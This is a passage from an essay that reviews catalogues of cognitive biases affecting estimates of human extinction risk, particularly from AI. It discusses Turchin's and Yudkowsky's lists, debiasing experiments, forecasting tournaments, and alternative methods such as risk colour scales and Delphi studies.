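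In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan give another reason to doubt such speed. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. An AI might design a medicine in an afternoon, for example, but doctors would still need years to test it on patients. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. They take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume this will lead to superintelligence. They argue for reforming institutions, and think societal resilience is the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

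Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan accept that AI is powerful and mainly doubt that it will change the world quickly, so they are not making the Einstein mistake. Yudkowsky could reply that a sufficiently capable machine would not wait for institutions to adapt. Settling the matter would require evidence about how much an AI can do without human cooperation.

In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) classifies the kinds of scepticism about AI risk, compares them with other kinds of scientific scepticism and suggests ways to reduce them, at least among AI researchers. His keywords include "AI Risk Denialism". In making this comparison, he assumes that the sceptics are wrong. Climate scientists can answer deniers with a long temperature record, but nobody has a comparable record for extinction by AI. AI researchers may well have a financial interest in believing that their work is safe, but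 that does not show that their arguments are bad.

### Biases in both directions

Roy-Stang and Davies (2025), in *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts*, avoid much of this difficulty by listing mental processes instead of mistaken conclusions. They chose the biases that seemed most relevant to AI from several existing lists, including Yudkowsky's, then dropped those for which they found weaker evidence or no convincing example.

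Most of these biases can make people either too frightened or too calm. A person who has just watched a film about killer robots may think AI more dangerous than it is, while one that portrays AI favorably may have the opposite effect. Repetition also makes claims more believable, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Constant headlines about extinction can persuade readers whether or not there is evidence behind them, and so can a company's repeated advertisements that its products are safe and thoroughly tested. People tend to underestimate this effect on themselves. They also remember emotional headlines, such as those about a death or a medical breakthrough, more easily than neutral ones.

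These biases could affect professionals as well as the public. Developers may fix the harms that come to mind first and launch a product without looking for others. If algorithmic discrimination is in the news, people may treat it as typical of all AI problems and neglect the others. Policymakers may give too much weight to whatever comes first or last in a report. People who estimate when someone will build safe human-level AI may pay too little attention to how often similar projects have succeeded.

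Roy-Stang and Davies suggest a remedy for each. Teams can write down many possible risks before choosing which to work on. A report can list the same options in a different random order for each policymaker, so that no option gains an overall advantage from its position. Reminding people to consider whether a claim is true seems to help them judge its accuracy. In experiments, graphs reduced base-rate neglect, and people judged probabilities better after drawing samples for themselves and hearing what causes false alarms. Fact-checking also helps against repeated falsehoods, but it is expensive.

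Most of this evidence comes from experiments on other subjects, so Roy-Stang and Davies's claims about AI are largely predictions, which they propose ways to test. For example, to find out whether first impressions matter, researchers could ask people to rate their first, intermediate and latest encounters with the idea of advanced AI from negative to positive, and see which ratings best predict their present views.

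Like Turchin, Roy-Stang and Davies are concerned that errors of judgement could contribute to a catastrophe, and they set out to extend Yudkowsky's list of biases. They are more cautious than Batin and Turchin about how biases combine. Researchers have named over 200 biases, sometimes giving the same one several names, and have hardly explored the relations between them. It is therefore unclear whether, on balance, biases lead people to overestimate or underestimate the risk. For example, a developer who sees successful products every day and a safety researcher who reads about disasters may both judge the risk by whatever comes to mind most easily, but knowing this does not show which of them is closer to the truth.

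## Whether a list of biases improves judgement

A long list of errors helps only if people make mistakes about extinction that experience won't correct, those mistakes are regular enough to describe in advance, and people who know about a mistake can avoid it. There is good evidence that people learn poorly from experience here and that many of their errors are regular, but the evidence that knowing about an error helps people avoid it is much more mixed.

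### The case for a long list

Experience can mislead people even about ordinary dangers. Yudkowsky describes how floods became rarer after engineers built dams and levees on flood plains, so people took fewer precautions. The floods that still came were so destructive that the average yearly damage rose. People seemed to treat the worst flood they had lived through as the worst possible. Survivors of a great flood can correct that mistake, but an extinction would leave nobody to learn from it. The nearest thing to a warning may be the eruption of Toba in about 73,000 BCE. Some researchers thought it had left only a few thousand people alive, though later archaeological finds have cast doubt on this.

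Errors about risk also follow patterns. In a 1978 study, Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues found that people thought accidents killed as many people as disease, when disease killed about 16 times as many. Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic then counted the deaths that two newspapers reported. People's errors closely followed the coverage, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.89 (1 would be a perfect match), so the counts could have predicted which dangers people would exaggerate.

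Someone who knows about a bias can sometimes design a better question. Yudkowsky imagines an expert on an explosive that would destroy the planet if a strong enough radio signal reached it. An interviewer asks first for the likely threshold, which the expert puts at around 4,000 terawatts, and then for a range that is 98 per cent certain to contain it. The expert offers 500 to 80,000 terawatts and calls 10 terawatts impossible. The Reactor Safety Study, a major American report from 1975, used the same method to question experts. An interviewer who knew about anchoring would not ask for the best guess first, because the expert will probably not move far enough away from it. One who knew about overconfidence would not simply accept that 10 terawatts is impossible.

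None of this requires a list of more than a hundred errors. Turchin's list is long partly because he likes long lists. "I like to create full exhaustive lists", he wrote in *A map typology of human extinction risks*, where he collected around 100 ways humanity could die out. He admitted that not all of them were really dangerous, and sorted them into a table to help predict new ones. One can defend a long list of errors on similar grounds. Nobody knows beforehand which error will spoil a particular estimate, so leaving out an important one could do more harm than including an irrelevant one, which wastes only a minute of the reader's time.

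### Objections to long lists

Irrelevant entries do more harm when people use the list against each other. Yudkowsky ends his chapter by warning that any true idea that makes people uncomfortable will seem to fit at least one psychological error. The problem grows with the length of the list. Suppose each entry has an independent 5 per cent chance of seeming to fit a sound argument. The chance that at least one seems to fit is about 40 per cent with ten entries and more than 99 per cent with a hundred. A critic who finds a match in the longer list therefore learns almost nothing about whether the argument is sound.

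Yudkowsky advised looking for factual errors first. A critic who finds some can point to those instead of the arguer's psychology, which hardly matters if there are none. Working out how often large asteroids hit the Earth requires studying astronomy and the historical record, not diagnosing the people who worry about asteroids. He still thought it better to know about biases than not. A critic who alleges a conjunction fallacy, for example, has to name the details that make a story less probable, which both sides can then discuss.

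People who study biases may also become better at defending what they already believe. Yudkowsky cites work by the political scientists Charles Taber and Milton Lodge, who found that people with strong political opinions judged opposing arguments more harshly than ones they agreed with. Participants who knew the most about politics did this more, because they had more material for objections. A catalogue of biases could give readers more such material.

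Another objection is that the catalogue mixes laboratory findings with logical fallacies, social pressures and disputed opinions. A list can easily grow this way when bias is defined broadly. *Cognitive Biases*, Dworkin and Steinhardt's notes for a forecasting course, defines a bias as any tendency of the brain that doesn't reliably lead to correct conclusions. But each kind of entry needs a different response. An assessor can fix a fallacy by redoing the reasoning, and can reduce social pressure by collecting opinions anonymously. A disputed opinion about discounting has no such fix, because people don't agree on the right answer.

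Turchin could point out that medical handbooks also list overlapping conditions of many kinds, and doctors find them useful. But a good handbook also includes tests and treatments. Dworkin and Steinhardt come closer to this by teaching forecasting techniques to counter biases.

Few of the catalogue's entries give the size or direction of the bias, and even a precise measurement may not apply to a new question. In one experiment that Yudkowsky describes, business students about to travel to Bangkok said what they would pay for insurance against terrorism. On average they offered $17.19 for cover on the flight home, $13.90 for both flights and $7.44 for the entire trip, although the last included the other two. The researchers could measure the error exactly because wider cover cannot be worth less, but nobody has a comparable check on an estimate of extinction.

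The list gives no way to weigh biases that push an estimate in opposite directions. An assessor who has put the risk at 1 per cent might decide that the estimate is too low, because nobody can remember an extinction, and also too high, because a vivid film has made one scenario easy to imagine.

A long list without priorities is also hard to use, as Yudkowsky's discussion of the space shuttle *Challenger* illustrates. After the shuttle exploded in 1986, the warning signs about its rubber seals looked obvious. But to prevent the disaster, engineers would have had to act on every warning that seemed equally serious at the time. Someone checking an estimate against a hundred unranked errors would similarly have to consider every one.

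### Experiments on reducing bias

Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested whether people can avoid a bias when told to. Participants judged whether a city had been negligent in not hiring someone to watch a drawbridge, which became blocked and caused a flood. They were to call the city negligent if it could have foreseen a flood risk above 10 per cent. Of those given only the information available beforehand, 24 per cent thought precautions were necessary. Of those who knew the flood had happened, 57 per cent found the city negligent. A third group also knew about the flood but was explicitly told to avoid hindsight bias. This made little difference, as 56 per cent of them found the city negligent.

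In *Know yourself*, an essay on biases in the study of existential risk, Harack writes that people who learn how others go wrong on a task often still make large mistakes themselves, and that paying them to do well often doesn't help. He concludes that good thinking takes practice and consistent feedback from outside.

Later research is more encouraging. In *Debiasing Decisions* (2015), Carey Morewedge and colleagues gave people a single training session. Some watched a video that explained three biases and how to reduce them, while others played a detective game that gave them practice and personal feedback. One experiment covered the tendency to explain other people's behaviour by their character, the belief that one is less biased than others, and confirmation bias. A second covered judging probability by resemblance, assuming that other people think as one does, and anchoring. The games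 reduced bias by at least 32 per cent immediately and 24 per cent two months or more later. The videos reduced it by at least 19 per cent both times.

A video that defines biases and gives examples is fairly close to a written list, so these results are some evidence that explanations can help. But each video covered three biases rather than a hundred. The researchers also measured the effect with questions designed to reveal those biases, whereas a person estimating the risk of extinction gets no hint about which bias to look for.

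In a more realistic test, Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) trained 290 graduate students to resist confirmation bias, some before and some after the students worked on a business case modelled on the *Challenger* launch. The students did not know the case was connected to the training. Those trained beforehand chose the disastrous option less often. This is good evidence that training can carry over to a new problem, though the problem still had a correct answer. Hans Korteling and colleagues (2021) reviewed the field and found only 12 adequate studies of whether such effects last, only one of which tested whether they carry over to other tasks and settings. They judged the evidence insufficient to show that training substantially improves real-life decisions.

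Forecasting tournaments test judgement on questions that nobody can answer yet. In a tournament that the US intelligence community sponsored from 2011, Barbara Mellers and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned volunteers to receive training or none, and to work alone or in teams. The training covered cognitive biases, but also taught people to start from how often similar events had happened and to average several estimates. Both training and teamwork improved accuracy. Welton Chang, Mellers and colleagues (2016) later analysed all four years of the tournament and found that less than an hour of training improved scores by 6 to 11 per cent.

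The researchers used the Brier score, which squares the gap between a forecast and the outcome, so large misses count heavily. If someone's forecasts were always 40 percentage points out, a 10 per cent better score would mean they were about 38 points out. The gain is small, but remarkable for under an hour's work. It came from a mixture of techniques, so no one can say how much the part about biases contributed. The forecasters also learned regularly how accurate they had been, which people who forecast extinction cannot do.

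Readers of a list may also apply it mainly to other people. Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich (2012) described classic biases to students and asked how prone they and their fellow students were to each. In two studies, one with 482 undergraduates, students tended to rate their peers as more biased than themselves. More intelligent students showed this "bias blind spot" at least as strongly as others. Students without the blind spot were no better at avoiding the biases.

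In 2015 Scopelliti and colleagues confirmed that the bias blind spot exists, but found it largely unrelated to intelligence. People with a larger blind spot were more likely to ignore advice and benefited less from training to reduce bias. A list of biases may therefore help these people least, although they need it most.

### Forecasts of extinction

If better judgement were enough to settle the size of the extinction risk, the estimates of careful forecasters and experts should converge after they have argued about it for long enough. *Forecasting Existential Risks*, by Ezra Karger and colleagues (2023), reports on a 2022 tournament that tested this. The tournament brought together 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams, and finally read other teams' arguments. The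 organisers offered prizes for persuasive reasoning as well as accuracy.

After months of this, the typical expert still put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6 per cent, and the typical superforecaster at 1 per cent. For extinction caused by artificial intelligence, the specialists gave 3 per cent and the superforecasters 0.38 per cent. Someone with a list of biases could easily explain away either group's estimates. The experts may have chosen their field because they were already worried, and spend their days thinking about disasters. The superforecasters may rely too much on how rarely the world changes dramatically, because that habit served them well on questions about the next few months. Both explanations are plausible, but neither shows which group's estimates are better.

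In 2025 the organisers checked the forecasts that had come due and found the two groups about equally accurate overall. Both had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters more so. The superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts had given 8.6 per cent. AI reached that standard in July 2025. This is a reason to trust the superforecasters less on the speed of AI progress, but someone who judges its speed correctly can still misjudge its dangers. The organisers found no relationship between forecasters' accuracy on these short-term questions and the risk of extinction they had predicted.

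### Landry's list

Forrest Landry, who writes about the design of civilisation and the risks of technology, compiled another long list in 2015. *Bias in Evaluating AGI X-Risks*, a series of online posts, adapts it to artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work). The series has much the same purpose as Turchin's catalogue, which is to help people "know, understand, and counteract" whatever distorts their estimates of extinction risk.

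Turchin lists errors specific to extinction separately, while Landry starts from well-known psychological biases and considers how each might affect an assessment. Landry's entries give each bias's usual name, a link to Wikipedia and a short description, which makes the biases easy to look up but adds little evidence. The sentences are broken into short lines so that readers can take in each part precisely. Landry pays more attention than Yudkowsky to distortions that arise only in groups.

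For the worst risks, Landry demands complete compensation for all bias. No known training comes close to that, and he leaves others to choose the procedures for achieving it. He also believes that no method of building safety into advanced AI can work in the long run. He therefore has a strong view on the question his list is meant to help readers judge, though that doesn't discredit the list. The list seems to have attracted little discussion, and its introduction on the Effective Altruism Forum drew no comments.

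### Alternatives to a list

Turchin later tried a different approach. In *Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks Communication Scale*, Turchin and Denkenberger (2017) propose rating risks on a six-colour scale, from white to purple, modelled on the Torino scale for asteroid danger. They rate AI red. Nanotechnology, synthetic biology, full-scale nuclear war and a large global food shortfall are orange. Natural pandemics, supervolcanoes and global warming are yellow, and asteroids are green.

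Turchin and Denkenberger argue that exact probabilities suggest more knowledge than anyone has. For example, one survey put the chance of human extinction this century at 19 per cent, although the uncertainty is far too large for the second digit to be meaningful. A single number also leaves out whether people can prevent the danger and how it interacts with other dangers. They therefore use intervals for the next 100 years, each covering a hundredfold range of probability. They note that a 5 per cent and a 25 per cent chance of an asteroid impact would call for nearly the same response.

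The colours may well prevent false precision, but choosing them still takes judgement. Expert opinion on AI ranges from "impossible" to "inevitable", and no single interval covers that. Turchin and Denkenberger also assume that any global catastrophe has at least a 1 per cent chance of leading to extinction. That minimum is 100 to 1,000 times higher than an estimate they quote from the climate scientist Luke Oman, who put the chance that a severe nuclear winter would kill everyone at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. They can defend it by pointing out that a weakened humanity might fall to a later disaster, but that is also a judgement.

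One can also examine the methods behind the estimates. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 67 numerical claims about 13 kinds of hazard. They rated each method on how rigorous it is, how well it handles uncertainty, how easily a small research group could use it, and how useful its results would be. The doomsday argument scored very high on ease of use but very low on the other three criteria. Different versions of it have produced estimates of a 20 per cent chance of extinction within a century and a less than 2.5 per cent chance within 5,100 years.

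Their review exposes problems that a search for biases could miss. Two groups of researchers estimated the risk that experiments on dangerous flu viruses would cause a pandemic. Both multiplied the chance of an infection in the laboratory by the chance that it would escape, but their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million. A reader can compare their inputs without knowing anything about the researchers' psychology. Beard and colleagues also found that people who study existential risk often repeat poorly made estimates when better ones exist, and checking for a better estimate is easier than checking oneself for a hundred biases.

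They found no single best method, but recommend wider use of structured ways of consulting experts, such as the Delphi technique. In a Delphi study, experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. Answering separately at first keeps them from anchoring on a colleague's number, and anonymity makes it easier to disagree with someone important. This works even if experts have a blind spot about their own biases. Such procedures can't create missing evidence, though, and in the 2022 tournament people exchanged arguments for months and still disagreed.

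### The catalogue's reception

There is little sign that anyone has used Turchin's catalogue. Bostrom wrote a foreword to the book and his institute listed it among its publications, but this shows interest in the book as a whole rather than in the catalogue. Vnutskih cites the book but quotes Yudkowsky when discussing how biases affect thinking about extinction. Roy-Stang and Davies also say they set out to extend Yudkowsky's list.

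Language probably explains much of this. The catalogue came out in Russian, and Turchin was unhappy with his attempts at an English translation. Yudkowsky's chapter appeared in English in a well-known Oxford volume and was short enough to read in an afternoon.
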